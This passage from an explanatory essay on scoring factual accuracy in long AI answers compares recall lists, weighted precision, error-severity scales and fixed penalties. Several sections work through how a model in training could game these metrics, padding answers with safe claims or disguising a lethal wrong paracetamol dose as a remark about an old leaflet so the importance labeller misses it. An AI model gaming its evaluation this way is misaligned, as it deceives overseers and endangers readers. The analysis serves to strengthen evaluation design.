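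Huang and Chen's printed formula for recall divides all the claims in an answer by K, including the unsupported ones, so adding false claims can raise the F1 score. An answer with 20 supported claims out of 25 scores 0.38 at K = 100, and adding 25 false claims raises that to 0.44. If recall is instead the number of supported claims divided by K, the same addition lowers the score from 0.32 to 0.27. The printed formula may be a misprint, but anyone who copied it into a training reward would be rewarding false claims.

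### Any true claim will do

The choice of K is somewhat arbitrary, even when it follows a rule such as the median. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that using one K for all questions overstates coverage on simple questions and understates it on complex ones. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) object that K depends on the models under evaluation. Adding a few long-winded models to the comparison raises the median and lowers the scores of concise models whose answers haven't changed.

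A more basic problem is that F1 at K does not depend on what the claims are about. At K = 10, the four safe claims that padded the long paracetamol answer increase its precision and raise its recall from 0.6 to 1, so the combined score rises from 0.67 to 0.91. Ten true statements about Mount Fuji would score a perfect 1 as an answer to the paracetamol question.

SAFE includes a relevance check that should catch the statements about Mount Fuji. Song and colleagues dropped it because it added time and cost and threw out claims worth checking. The cap gives some protection against padding, because once an answer has K supported claims, more of them can raise the score only through precision. Until then, padding with supported claims can raise both precision and recall.

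F1 at K is still used despite these objections, probably because it is convenient. It needs no reference answer, so it works on any prompt. *VeriScore* is still a standard point of comparison for newer methods such as *ElementCheck* (2026).

### Nuggets and pyramids

Lists of expected facts are older than chatbots. In 2003, the question-answering track of TREC, a series of evaluations organized by the US standards agency NIST, used them to score answers to questions asking who someone was or what something was. As Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Great Nugget Recall*, a human assessor first wrote a list of "nuggets", facts that an answer either clearly contains or clearly doesn't. The assessor labelled each nugget "vital" if a good answer had to include it and "okay" otherwise, then marked which nuggets each system's answer contained.

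Recall was the share of vital nuggets in the answer. Precision was harder, because the assessors would have had to count every piece of information in every answer. TREC used length instead. Each nugget in the answer, vital or okay, earned an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. An answer within its total allowance had a precision of 1, and a longer one had a precision of

allowance / length

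Suppose an answer of 800 characters contains three of the four vital nuggets and one okay nugget. Its recall is 0.75, its allowance is 400 characters, and its precision is 0.5. The 2003 formula treated recall as five times as important as precision, so the answer scores 0.74.

This kind of precision measures only brevity, so a false sentence lowers the score no more than a true sentence of the same length that contains no nugget.

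The pyramid method, developed for summaries soon afterwards, divides the judgment among several people. Each person summarizes the same documents, and annotators identify the pieces of content that the summaries share. Each piece's weight is the number of people who included it. A new summary's score is the total weight of its content divided by the highest total possible with the same number of pieces.

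If four pharmacists wrote about paracetamol, all four might mention the maximum dose and the risk to the liver, while only one might mention the year Tylenol went on sale. An answer with the correct dose and the correct year would score (4 + 1) / (4 + 4), or 0.63. Replacing the year with the risk to the liver would raise the score to 1. The method uses a vote instead of one person's opinion to decide what matters, but it requires paying four pharmacists.

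### Automating the list

For the TREC 2024 track on systems that search for documents and then write an answer, NIST assessors needed about two and a half hours per question to write a list of expected facts by hand. Pradeep and colleagues automated this work with AutoNuggetizer, a system that uses GPT-4o. The model reads documents related to the question and keeps updating a list of up to 30 short facts, called nuggets. It then labels each nugget vital or okay, and the system keeps the 20 most important. In a separate step, the model labels each nugget by whether an answer contains it fully, partly or not at all. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer contains fully.

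Pradeep and colleagues compared these scores with scores from human assessors for 45 sets of answers to 56 questions. The assessors edited a machine-written draft of the list for 36 questions and wrote the list from scratch for the other 20. They did the matching themselves for all 56. The table shows how well the two kinds of scores agree on the ranking of the systems, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

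| Human list | Agreement on systems' overall ranking (τ) |
|---|---|
| Edited machine draft | 0.89 |
| Written from scratch | 0.73 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.89 means the two methods put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order. On single questions, though, the average agreement with the edited lists was only 0.49, or about 75% of pairs. Mistakes on single questions average out in a benchmark but matter more in training, where each answer gets its own reward.

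The lists cause some of this disagreement. When GPT-4o did only the matching, using the human-edited lists, agreement on single questions rose from 0.49 to 0.66.

AutoNuggetizer measures recall alone. An answer with every vital nugget gets full marks even if it also recommends 8 grams of paracetamol.

### Lists from models and lists from people

Liu and colleagues measured both precision and recall on FactRBench, a benchmark of 1,096 questions, and built its lists of expected facts in two ways. For 649 questions that users had asked chatbots, they collected answers from four language models, including GPT-4o, and kept the claims that passed a web check. For the other 447, which came from Reddit forums on science, history, engineering and economics, they extracted the facts from popular human answers.

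They extract and check claims with their own tool, VeriFact. It starts from SAFE's claims and uses three language models to find the ones that have lost essential context. In one example, SAFE extracts the claim that the price of gold could drop by 20% to 50% or more but omits the condition that people stop wanting gold jewelry. When annotators completed such claims by hand, 24.9% received a different verdict, and many fewer counted as supported.

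The source of the list made an enormous difference to recall.

| Model | Precision, chatbot questions | Recall, list from models | Precision, Reddit questions | Recall, list from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 77.1% | 80.7% | 16.5% |
| Mistral-123B | 85.2% | 67.3% | 77.9% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8% | 52.0% | 70.7% | 12.8% |

GPT-4o helped to write the lists for the chatbot questions, and Liu and colleagues warn that its recall there may be inflated. It scores ten points higher than Mistral-123B, which didn't contribute, on the lists from models, but the two are level on the lists from people. Helping to write the lists could therefore have raised GPT-4o's recall by up to about ten points.

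That still leaves a gap of about 50 points for Mistral-123B, which wasn't used to make either set of lists. The questions differ, and the Reddit ones may be harder, but precision fell by only seven points. Liu and colleagues think the main reason is that people's answers vary much more than models' answers. If so, a recall of 67% mostly means that Mistral-123B's answers resemble those of other chatbots.

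One of their examples shows what recall adds. Someone asks why English isn't the official language of the United States, given that every official document is in English. Llama 3.1 70B replies that the country has no official language at the federal level, but never explains why. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 33.7%. The low recall is fair, but the response still covers a third of the expected facts without answering the question. Evidently the list includes plenty of background, and background counts as much as the explanation.

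### Deciding whether a fact is covered

A list of expected facts is useful only if the scorer can tell which of them an answer contains. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) concentrates on this matching step, and defines recall as the share of listed facts entailed by one or more claims in the answer. Its example is a question about influential European film directors. An answer that refers to Federico Fellini only as "Il Maestro" still covers him, but one that mentions Jean-Luc Godard only as another director's inspiration doesn't cover Godard.

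For each listed fact, LongRecall looks for claims in the answer that share words with it, and a language model checks whether those claims entail the fact. If they don't, LongRecall looks for claims with a similar meaning and repeats the check. Ardestani and colleagues compared this method with plain word matching and with a single prompt that contains all the facts and all the claims. The F1 scores below measure how accurate the matching is, so a perfect matcher would score 1 even if the answers were poor.

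| Method | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Single prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| LongRecall, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall, Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The questions in QAMPARI and RoMQA ask for lists, such as films or people, and LongRecall does well on them. ExpertQA has paragraphs written by specialists, which are closer to what people want from a long answer. On ExpertQA, LongRecall with Qwen found only 44% of the true matches. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, labeled which matches were true, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on a small sample. A low recall score on such material may therefore mean that the matcher missed facts the answer contains. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small model from 2024, and a current model might do the whole comparison in one prompt.

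Language models also tend to be stricter than people about what counts as a match. When an answer described the town of Pittston correctly but didn't name its county, the human judges counted it as a match and the models didn't. Pradeep and colleagues found the same tendency at TREC. So automatic recall scores are probably somewhat too low. This matters little for rankings but a lot for a statement like "the model omits 80% of the relevant facts".

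### Weighting facts by importance

In April 2026, Jafari and colleagues brought back the idea that some facts matter more than others. Their system retrieves documents for a question, extracts facts from them and merges near-duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The importance of a fact is

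α × (relevance − 1) / 4 + β × (salience − 1) / 4

where α and β set the balance between the two ratings. The most important facts form the list, and weighted recall is the total importance of the covered facts divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list.

Suppose α and β are both 1 and the list for paracetamol has two facts. The maximum dose gets 5 for both relevance and salience, so its importance is 2. The year Tylenol went on sale gets 2 for relevance and 1 for salience, so its importance is 0.25. An answer that gives only the dose has a weighted recall of 0.89, and one that gives only the year has 0.11. Unweighted recall would be 0.5 for both.

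Jafari and colleagues tested six models on biographies, LongFact, and LongForm (a varied set of writing prompts). They found that models cover the few most important facts better than the full list. The table shows unweighted results for three of the models.

| Model | Biographies: precision / recall | LongFact: precision / recall | LongForm: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0% / 9.9% | 34.4% / 31.8% | 27.7% / 8.5% |
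| GPT-4o mini | 13.3% / 9.1% | 38.6% / 42.6% | 33.4% / 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1% / 10.9% | 28.6% / 44.4% | 24.5% / 8.3% |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that current models do much better on precision than on recall. That holds for LongForm and, by a smaller margin, for biographies, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

### When the documents have gaps

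The biography results are suspiciously bad. The prompts name the same 183 people that Min and colleagues used for FActScore, where human annotators found 58% of ChatGPT's claims supported. Llama 3.1 70B is a later model, so it is hard to believe that only 14% of its claims about these people are right. Recall looks just as odd, since GPT-4o mini made about 28 claims per biography but covered, on average, one of the eleven facts on the list.

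The most likely explanation is that the retrieved documents were missing much of what is true about these people, or were sometimes about someone else. Jafari and colleagues report that most failed claims lacked support and far fewer contradicted the evidence, which is consistent with this explanation. They also acknowledge that missing or noisy documents can distort recall. Their figures mix the models' omissions with the effects of gaps in the documents, so I would be wary of concluding that models leave out nine tenths of what matters about a person.

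If none of the documents mentions that alcohol makes a paracetamol overdose more dangerous, an answer gets the same recall score whether or not it includes that warning.

An error in the documents is worse, because Jafari and colleagues instruct the judge to treat every listed fact as true and check precision against the same documents. If a web page wrongly put the maximum dose at 8 grams, an answer with that dose could score higher on both recall and precision than an answer with the correct dose.

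Lists also go out of date. An executive order made English the official language of the United States in March 2025, so the expected facts for Liu and colleagues' example now explain something that is no longer true.

### A narrow question and an open one

A target number of facts, K, and a list of expected facts fail on different questions. "What is the maximum adult dose of paracetamol in 24 hours?" has one expected fact, while "What are the top-10 restaurants in Tokyo?" has no settled answer. Suppose K is 4 for the first question and 30 for the second, and the Tokyo list comes from a guidebook that gives three facts about each of ten restaurants. Every claim in the answers below is true.

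| Answer | F1 at K | F1 with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Dose: "4 grams" | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Dose: four facts about paracetamol, but no dose | 1.00 | 0 |
| Tokyo: 30 facts about the guidebook's ten restaurants | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tokyo: 30 facts about ten equally good restaurants, two of them in the guidebook | 1.00 | 0.33 |

On the narrow question, F1 at K gives a higher score to the useless answer. Song and colleagues' results for FreshQA show a milder version of this effect. GPT-4o, the best model overall, wrote 2.6 sentences per answer and scored 58.2, while Claude 3 Haiku wrote 5.5 sentences and scored 77.9. Haiku's precision was only seven points higher, but its recall was 34 points higher.

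On the open question, an answer scores lower if its choices differ from the guidebook's, even when the difference is only a matter of taste. Liu and colleagues cite the Tokyo question as an example of the kind they removed, because nobody could compile a complete list for it. After this filtering and a human check, 649 of the 1,000 chatbot questions remained, so their recall figures cover only questions with a reasonably definite answer.

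Pooling several guidebooks wouldn't solve the problem. If the pooled list had forty restaurants, even an excellent top ten could cover only a quarter of it. A scorer could instead give full recall for any ten of the forty. This again sets a target number, but only restaurants on the list count toward it.

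## Weighing one serious error against many minor ones

Suppose two answers about paracetamol each make 40 claims and cover the same points. Answer A gets only the maximum dose wrong, but the dose it gives could kill. Answer B gives the right dose but gets four dates wrong in a passage on the drug's history. A's factual precision is 39/40, or 97.5%, and B's is 36/40, or 90%, so A scores higher even though B is the better answer to give someone.

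The dose is the more serious error, but "serious" can mean several things. An error can be serious because the claim is important to the question. If someone asks when Tylenol went on sale, the year is the whole answer, though a wrong year harms nobody. An error can also be serious because believing it could harm the reader. A wrong dose mentioned in passing in an answer about Tylenol's history is dangerous even though the dose is irrelevant to the question.

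The seriousness of an error also depends on how many other claims it makes worthless. *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which someone asks which is China's largest ethnic minority and what its culture is like. A model names the Han, who are the majority (the right answer is the Zhuang). Its next three claims, about the size, distribution and origins of the Han, are all true, so its precision is 75%, but none of them is useful to someone who asked about a minority.

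Claims that depend on each other can also make an answer look worse than it is. If answer A then calculated the number of tablets per day and per dose from its wrong maximum, one mistake would count as three. In machine translation, W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a glossary for a scheme that grades translation errors, includes an option to lower the count when the same error recurs. The formulas below account for importance or harm, but don't make a similar adjustment for dependent claims.

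### Falsifying the key fact

In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing scores detect an error in the fact that matters most. They took 6,733 questions from six datasets and had GPT-4o answer each in a paragraph. GPT-4o then made two copies of each answer, changing as little as possible, with the most important piece of information left out of one and falsified in the other.

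For example, one question asks which tribe Geronimo led. The normal answer says the Apache, the second version drops that sentence, and the third says the Sioux. (The third also says that he belonged to a band of the Chiricahua Apache, so it contradicts itself.)

The proposed metrics, called VITAL, add one step to the usual pipeline. A language model, again GPT-4o, reads the question and the list of claims and labels each claim "vital", "okay" or "less important", regardless of whether it is true. Precision is then calculated over the vital claims alone:

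vital precision = (supported vital claims) / (all vital claims)

A stricter version flags an answer if any vital claim is unsupported. The table shows both, next to FActScore's ordinary precision.

| | Normal answer | Key fact missing | Key fact false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3,000 single-answer questions** | | | |
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers flagged | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
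| **3,733 open questions** | | | |
| FActScore | 83.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Vital precision | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.4% |
| Answers flagged | 52.7% | 45.5% | 73.8% |

On single-answer questions, falsifying the key fact lowers FActScore by 6 points and vital precision by 24. Most of the difference arises because vital precision is computed over fewer claims. These answers average about 22 claims, of which four or five are vital, so one wrong claim should lower ordinary precision by about 4.5 points and vital precision by about 22.

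In the falsified answers to these questions, precision is only about 60% over the first few claims, and it rises as later, true claims dilute the early errors.

The gap is smaller for open questions, such as a request for a biography, because GPT-4o labels 39% of their claims vital, compared with 19% for single-answer questions. With about 12 vital claims per answer, one error matters less. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether a person's occupation, achievements or birthplace matters most in a biography. A labeller that can't rank these facts by importance will label them all vital.

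In the test, 45% of normal (unaltered) answers were flagged. Some of those flags presumably caught GPT-4o's own mistakes, but others may be false alarms, since an unsupported claim can be true. If one answer in 20 had a falsified key fact and the rest were like these normal answers, only about 9% of the flagged answers would be the falsified ones. The test doesn't show how many of the other flags would point to genuine mistakes.

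Leaving out the key fact makes an answer slightly less likely to be flagged, because a missing claim can't be marked unsupported. To catch omissions, Wanner and colleagues also flag any answer that lacks a vital item from a list of expected facts (the "nuggets" of the previous section). On single-answer questions, this check flags 54% of normal answers and 68% of those with the key fact missing. On open questions, the figures are 87% and 91%, so the flag is nearly useless. They are so high because an open question has about ten vital nuggets, and hardly any paragraph contains them all.

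The test may also overstate how good the labels are. GPT-4o chose which fact to falsify and then chose which claims were vital, so the two choices would tend to agree. A person who asked the question might have picked a different fact.

### Weighted precision

Vital precision ignores everything that isn't vital. A milder remedy keeps all the claims and gives them different weights. Ning and colleagues define

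weighted precision = (total weight of supported claims) / (total weight of all claims)

The weights come from a version of the pyramid method that uses models instead of people. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus each answer the question. A claim gets a weight of 4 if all three make it, 3 if two do, and 2 if only one does.

In the example about China's minorities, a second model, Alice, correctly names the Zhuang but gives their population as over 18 million. This counts as an error because the right figure is over 19 million, although "over 18 million" is also literally true. Alice and Bob each have one wrong claim out of four. If the claim that names the minority has a weight of 4 and the others have a weight of 2 each, Alice scores 8/10 and Bob scores 6/10.

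That calculation assumes that Bob's false claim gets the weight of the true claim it replaced. But the method weights each claim by looking it up in the reference answers, and those answers, which come from three strong models, are unlikely to include the claim that the largest minority is the Han. Taken literally, the method gives a false claim a high weight only if the reference answers contain it too. VITAL avoids this problem because it labels claims by whether they address the question, and a wrong answer does that as directly as a right one.

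The range of weights is also too narrow for the paracetamol example. Let the wrong dose weigh r times as much as any other claim. Then

A = 39 / (39 + r)

B = (35 + r) / (39 + r)

When two answers cover the same points, one serious error outweighs n minor ones only if its weight is more than n times the weight of each minor error. If answer A has one serious error and answer B has four minor ones, A scores lower only if r, the ratio of the serious error's weight to a minor error's, is greater than 4. With weights from 2 to 4, r can't exceed 2, so A can't score below B.

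Ning and colleagues checked the scores against the judgments of two people with undergraduate degrees, who rated the models' answers to 50 questions. The ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the weighted F1 score (p = 0.036). That p-value is consistent with a correlation across the nine models tested, which is a small sample. The paper doesn't give the correlation for unweighted F1, so we can't tell from this result whether the weights helped.

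### Grading severity from 0 to 4

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) rates errors by severity, whether or not they concern the main point. In this benchmark, 21 open-weight models each answer 10,000 questions, and other language models rate every answer in half-point steps.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | correct |
| 0.5–1 | imprecise, but the gist survives |
| 1.5–2 | moderate factual error |
| 2.5–3 | substantial error that would mislead a typical reader |
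| 3.5–4 | fabrication: confident assertion of invented information |

The top of the scale depends more on the kind of error than on its consequences. An invented anecdote about a minor poet could score 4, while a real but misremembered drug dose might score 3. Wang found that human raters classed 39% of the high-severity errors as fabrications and none of the lowest-severity ones, but this is less surprising because the scale puts fabrications at the top by definition.

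Wang borrows a formula from seismology, where it relates the number of earthquakes to their magnitude:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m. If b is 1, N(m) falls by a factor of ten with each extra point of severity. A lower b means that a larger share of a model's errors are severe. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6% of the questions, but b was 0.66 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral, so N(m) falls by a factor of about 4.5 per point for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral.

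This comparison is less reliable than it looks because each model's slope starts at a different severity. In the results from model judges, DeepSeek's slope covers all its errors, while Ministral's covers only those of 2.5 or more. Wang reports that 31 of the 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different slopes. If every model's slope starts at the same severity, the number ranges from 2 to 38, depending on the severity chosen. A larger headline figure, 85 pairs, uses "human-consensus" scores for 186,521 answers, although the human study that Wang describes covers 519. The results show that models with the same error rate can differ in how bad their errors are, but they don't establish how often this happens.

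In the same work, Wang tried to use the pattern of errors on easy questions to predict how many serious errors each model would make on hard ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models and too low for the other 17. Serious errors probably have to be counted directly, which takes many answers when such errors are rare.

### Fixed penalties

People who evaluate translations have weighed errors like this for years. Their scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), sorts errors into classes and subtracts a fixed penalty for each. In the largest study of its time, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark the errors in news translations by people and machines, with these weights:

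| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Passage too garbled to analyse | 25 |
| Major | 5 |
| Minor | 1 |
| Minor, punctuation only | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |

Most punctuation errors are minor, but dropping the comma from "Let's eat, grandma" is major. Among ten Chinese-to-English human translators and systems, one human lost the most points to minor errors but still came second overall because they made few major ones.

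*MQM-APE* (2024) uses a version with a separate class for critical errors:

score = −25 × critical − 5 × major − minor, with a minimum of −25

This formula has no denominator, so a writer can't reduce the penalty for a critical error by adding true sentences. But one critical error already brings the score to its minimum of −25, so further errors don't lower it.

*LQM* (2026), another translation metric, divides the penalties by the number of words:

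score = 100 × (1 − total penalty / words), with a minimum of 0

Dividing the penalty by length makes long and short texts comparable, but a serious error again counts for less in a longer text. One critical error leaves a 100-word text with 75 points and a 1,000-word text with 97.5.

The table applies the rules so far to the two paracetamol answers, assuming that each has 400 words and five vital claims, including the dose. The wrong dose counts as a critical error, and each wrong date counts as a minor one.

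| Rule | A: wrong dose | B: four wrong dates | Which is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 97.5% | 90.0% | A |
| Weighted precision (dose 4, other claims 2) | 95.1% | 90.2% | A |
| Vital precision | 80% | 100% | B |
| Fixed penalties | −25 | −4 | B |
| Penalties divided by words | 93.8 | 99.0 | B |

Fixed penalties suit translation because the original text determines what the translation should contain, and omissions count as errors. A chatbot's answer has no such original, so an empty answer would get a perfect score of 0. For chatbots, the penalties should therefore be combined with a measure of recall.

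### Negative points in HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, combines penalties with credit for useful content. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria written by physicians. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring: each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a language model decides which ones an answer meets. The score for a conversation is

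(points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (total of the positive points available)

Suppose a paracetamol rubric gives 10 points for the correct maximum dose, 5 for a warning about liver damage and 5 for a warning that cold remedies also contain the drug, and deducts 10 for a dose above the limit. If answer A contains both warnings but gives too high a dose, it scores (5 + 5 − 10)/20, or 0. Answer B scores 20/20 because no criterion covers its errors about the history of Tylenol. An answer with only the wrong dose scores −0.5. Scores are averaged over conversations before any negative result is raised to zero, so this −0.5 would cancel half of a perfect score in another conversation.

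The rubric sets in advance which errors matter, so an error that the physicians didn't anticipate lowers the score only if it also stops the answer from meeting a positive criterion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also warns that longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, so it subtracts 2.99 points (out of 100) for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points to shorter answers at the same rate. Before this adjustment, GPT-5.1 leads GPT-5, 64.2 to 63.1. Afterwards it trails GPT-5, 50.9 to 57.7, because its answers averaged about 4,200 characters, compared with about 2,900 for GPT-5.

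The survey also reports a drop of a third in worst-case performance on HealthBench, among models from 2025 or earlier. Negative points lower a harmful answer's score, but a few such answers can still go unnoticed in an average over thousands of conversations.

### By claim or by answer

The simplest remedy is to report the share of answers with at least one major error. This requires a line between major and minor errors but no other weights. OpenAI's 2025 chart for GPT-5 shows this figure next to the share of wrong claims and the number of correct claims per answer.

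| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

From o3 to the thinking version of GPT-5, the share of wrong claims fell by 65% and the share of answers with a major error fell by 78%. The number of correct claims hardly changed, so the newer model didn't achieve this by saying much less. The main version of GPT-5, however, made about one fewer correct claim per answer than GPT-4o, so some of its improvement may come from making fewer claims.

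Answers to short factual questions usually contain a single claim, so counting errors by claim or by answer gives the same result. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* quotes such results from the GPT-5 system card, where GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 26% of questions incorrectly and o4-mini answered 75% incorrectly.

OpenAI changed its published measures from one card to the next in 2026. The July card for GPT-5.6 counts only by answer, reporting whether the new answer in a user-flagged conversation contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August update, gives both the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one, for ordinary factual prompts, user-flagged prompts, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets.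 The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's were more than 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial set but only about 30% lower on the other two.

These measures no longer use the word "major". The August update accounts for severity by choosing high-stakes questions, but it counts all errors equally, so a misspelt judge's name in a legal answer matters as much as a wrong deadline for an appeal. The July card does describe a severity scale, from 0 to 4, which OpenAI uses when monitoring its coding agents for misbehaviour. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. A similar definition might work for factual errors.

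### Who sets the weights?

Every remedy so far requires someone to decide how much worse one error is than another, and there is no agreed way to do this. Wanner and colleagues admit that it isn't clear where these values should come from. They tried weights that decline steadily from the most important claim to the least, but left them out of the main metrics because this weighting assumes that no two claims are equally important.

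Even the well-established MQM weights vary. The default multiplier for the most serious errors is 25 in *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to the scheme, and 10 in *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024). Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still separated the systems. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it doesn't measure how much damage a major error does. They also dropped MQM's "critical" class, arguing that its definition often depends on context and that raters would disagree about it.

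A language model that assigns the weights may not judge severity as people do. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 25 students and four models rate picture descriptions from 0 to 100. Each description had one error, in a person's age or gender or in the colour or type of their clothing. The students penalised gender errors most, then colour, age and clothing type. Only one model, Doubao, ranked the errors in the same order, and its ratings often did not clearly separate the error types. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models were more lenient about colour than the students were. On average, the students rated descriptions with colour errors 16 points lower than those with age errors, while GPT-4o rated them about 2 points higher.

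People's judgments of which errors are worst also vary between studies. In an earlier study with a similar design, colour errors came out worst and age errors mildest. Sun and colleagues suggest the setting may explain the difference, since their participants came to a laboratory and the earlier ones worked online. Whatever the reason, how people judge errors about the colour of a shirt may be a poor guide to how they would judge errors about drug doses.

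In Wang's results, agreement between individual raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.66 for people and 0.37 for model judges. A manual check found that 33.5% of the model judges' scores of 2 were too severe, compared with 13.7% of the people's. But when Wang used each set of ratings to rank 15 models by their slopes, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.89. Model judges may therefore be reliable enough to compare models on average, but not to score any particular answer.

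One reply to the objection is that equal weights are also a choice, and a hard one to defend. Another is that the exact number often doesn't matter. Answer B beats answer A at any weight above 4, so people who prefer 5, 10 or 25 would all rank B first. If B had ten wrong dates, they would disagree, because A would win at a weight of 5, the two would tie at 10, and B would win at 25. An evaluator can score the answers with several sets of weights and report which rankings change.

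In HealthBench, physicians set the weights for each conversation. This is expensive, but physicians know how much harm an error such as a wrong dose can do. Wang recommends publishing error counts by severity instead of a single score. These counts help a reader choose between models, but they are less useful in training, where an optimizer usually needs one score per answer and someone still has to choose the weights.

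### Hiding an error among the details

When some claims count for more than others, a model can raise its score by making a risky claim look unimportant. Suppose answer A has five vital claims and only the dose is wrong. Its vital precision is 4/5, and the strict version of VITAL flags it. The model could then replace the sentence on the maximum dose with a remark that an early Tylenol leaflet listed the same lethal figure as the daily limit. The labeller may well rate this claim as less important because it is about an old leaflet. If so, vital precision rises to 4/4 and the flag disappears, although the lethal figure is still the only dose in the answer.

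To change how the dose is labelled, the model has to change what the claim is about. Writing "incidentally" in front of the dose probably wouldn't work, because VITAL's labeller receives the question and the extracted claims, and the extractor would normally drop such a word. The model could also pad the answer with safe vital claims, for example that paracetamol has a maximum dose, that the limit applies to 24 hours and that exceeding it is dangerous. This would raise vital precision from 4/5 to 7/8, but the strict version would still flag the answer.

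These examples are constructed. Wanner and colleagues used their labels to evaluate finished answers and didn't train a model on them, but they warn that a labelling model's biases can lead it to give parts of an answer too much or too little weight. Wang has a related worry that a developer could use severity scores to keep the error rate low while shifting failures into rarer but more serious errors.

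Rating harm separately from importance would help with the leaflet, because following it could kill a reader whatever the question was. Checking the answer against the pharmacist's list of expected facts would also help, because the correct dose would still be missing and the model can't relabel the list by presenting its own claims differently.

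## When adding one more claim raises the score

A model in training can change which claims it makes. After writing that paracetamol relieves pain and lowers fever, it can stop there or add the year Tylenol was launched, which it is unsure of. Whether the year is worth adding depends on how likely it is to be right and on the aggregation rule.

The break-even probability is the probability of being true above which adding a claim raises the expected score, meaning the average score over many such additions. The values below assume that the model has accurate estimates of how likely each claim is to be true, that the claims are true or false independently of one another, and that the checker makes no mistakes.

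| Rule | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Precision | the current precision, S/T |
| F1 at K, fewer than K supported claims | half the current score, S/(T + K) |
| F1 at K, K or more supported claims | about the current precision |
| 1 point per correct claim, minus L per error | L/(1 + L) |
| All-or-nothing | 1 |

If an answer has S supported claims out of T, adding a claim that is true with probability p changes its expected precision from S/T to (S + p)/(T + 1), which is an increase only if p is higher than S/T. The long paracetamol answer has six supported claims out of eight, so adding a claim with a 70% chance of being true would lower its expected precision from 75% to 74.4%. The answer with the highest expected precision is therefore the model's single safest claim, because any second claim is at best equally likely to be true and can't raise the average.

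F1 at K is far more lenient. Below the cap, precision is S/T and recall is S/K, and their harmonic mean simplifies to

F1 at K = 2S / (T + K)

Adding a claim with probability p of being true changes the expected score to 2(S + p)/(T + K + 1). This is an improvement if p is above S/(T + K), which is half the current score. At K = 10 the long paracetamol answer scores 0.67, so another claim raises its expected score if that claim has more than a one in three chance of being true. The score can't exceed 1, so the threshold can't exceed 0.5. Below the cap, any claim that is more likely true than false therefore raises the expected score, and so do some claims that are more likely false.

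Once an answer has K supported claims, only higher precision can raise its score, so the break-even probability for adding another claim jumps. With K = 30, the break-even is 0.44 for an answer with 29 of 36 claims supported, and about 0.82 after two more supported claims, at 31 of 38.

A fixed penalty avoids these shifts. If each correct claim earns 1 point and each error loses L points, adding a claim with probability p of being correct changes the score by p − L(1 − p) on average. This is positive if p is above L/(1 + L), which is 0.5 for L = 1, 0.75 for L = 3 and 0.9 for L = 9. The threshold doesn't depend on the length or quality of the rest of the answer. If the penalty varies with the severity of the error, each claim has its own threshold. For example, if a wrong dose loses 10 points, stating a dose raises the expected score only if it is more than about 91% likely to be correct.

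This score is a total, and dividing it by T to make long and short answers comparable would change what it rewards. The result would be (1 + L) × S/T − L, which is precision on a different scale. The break-even would again be the current precision, and the best answer would again be the single safest claim.

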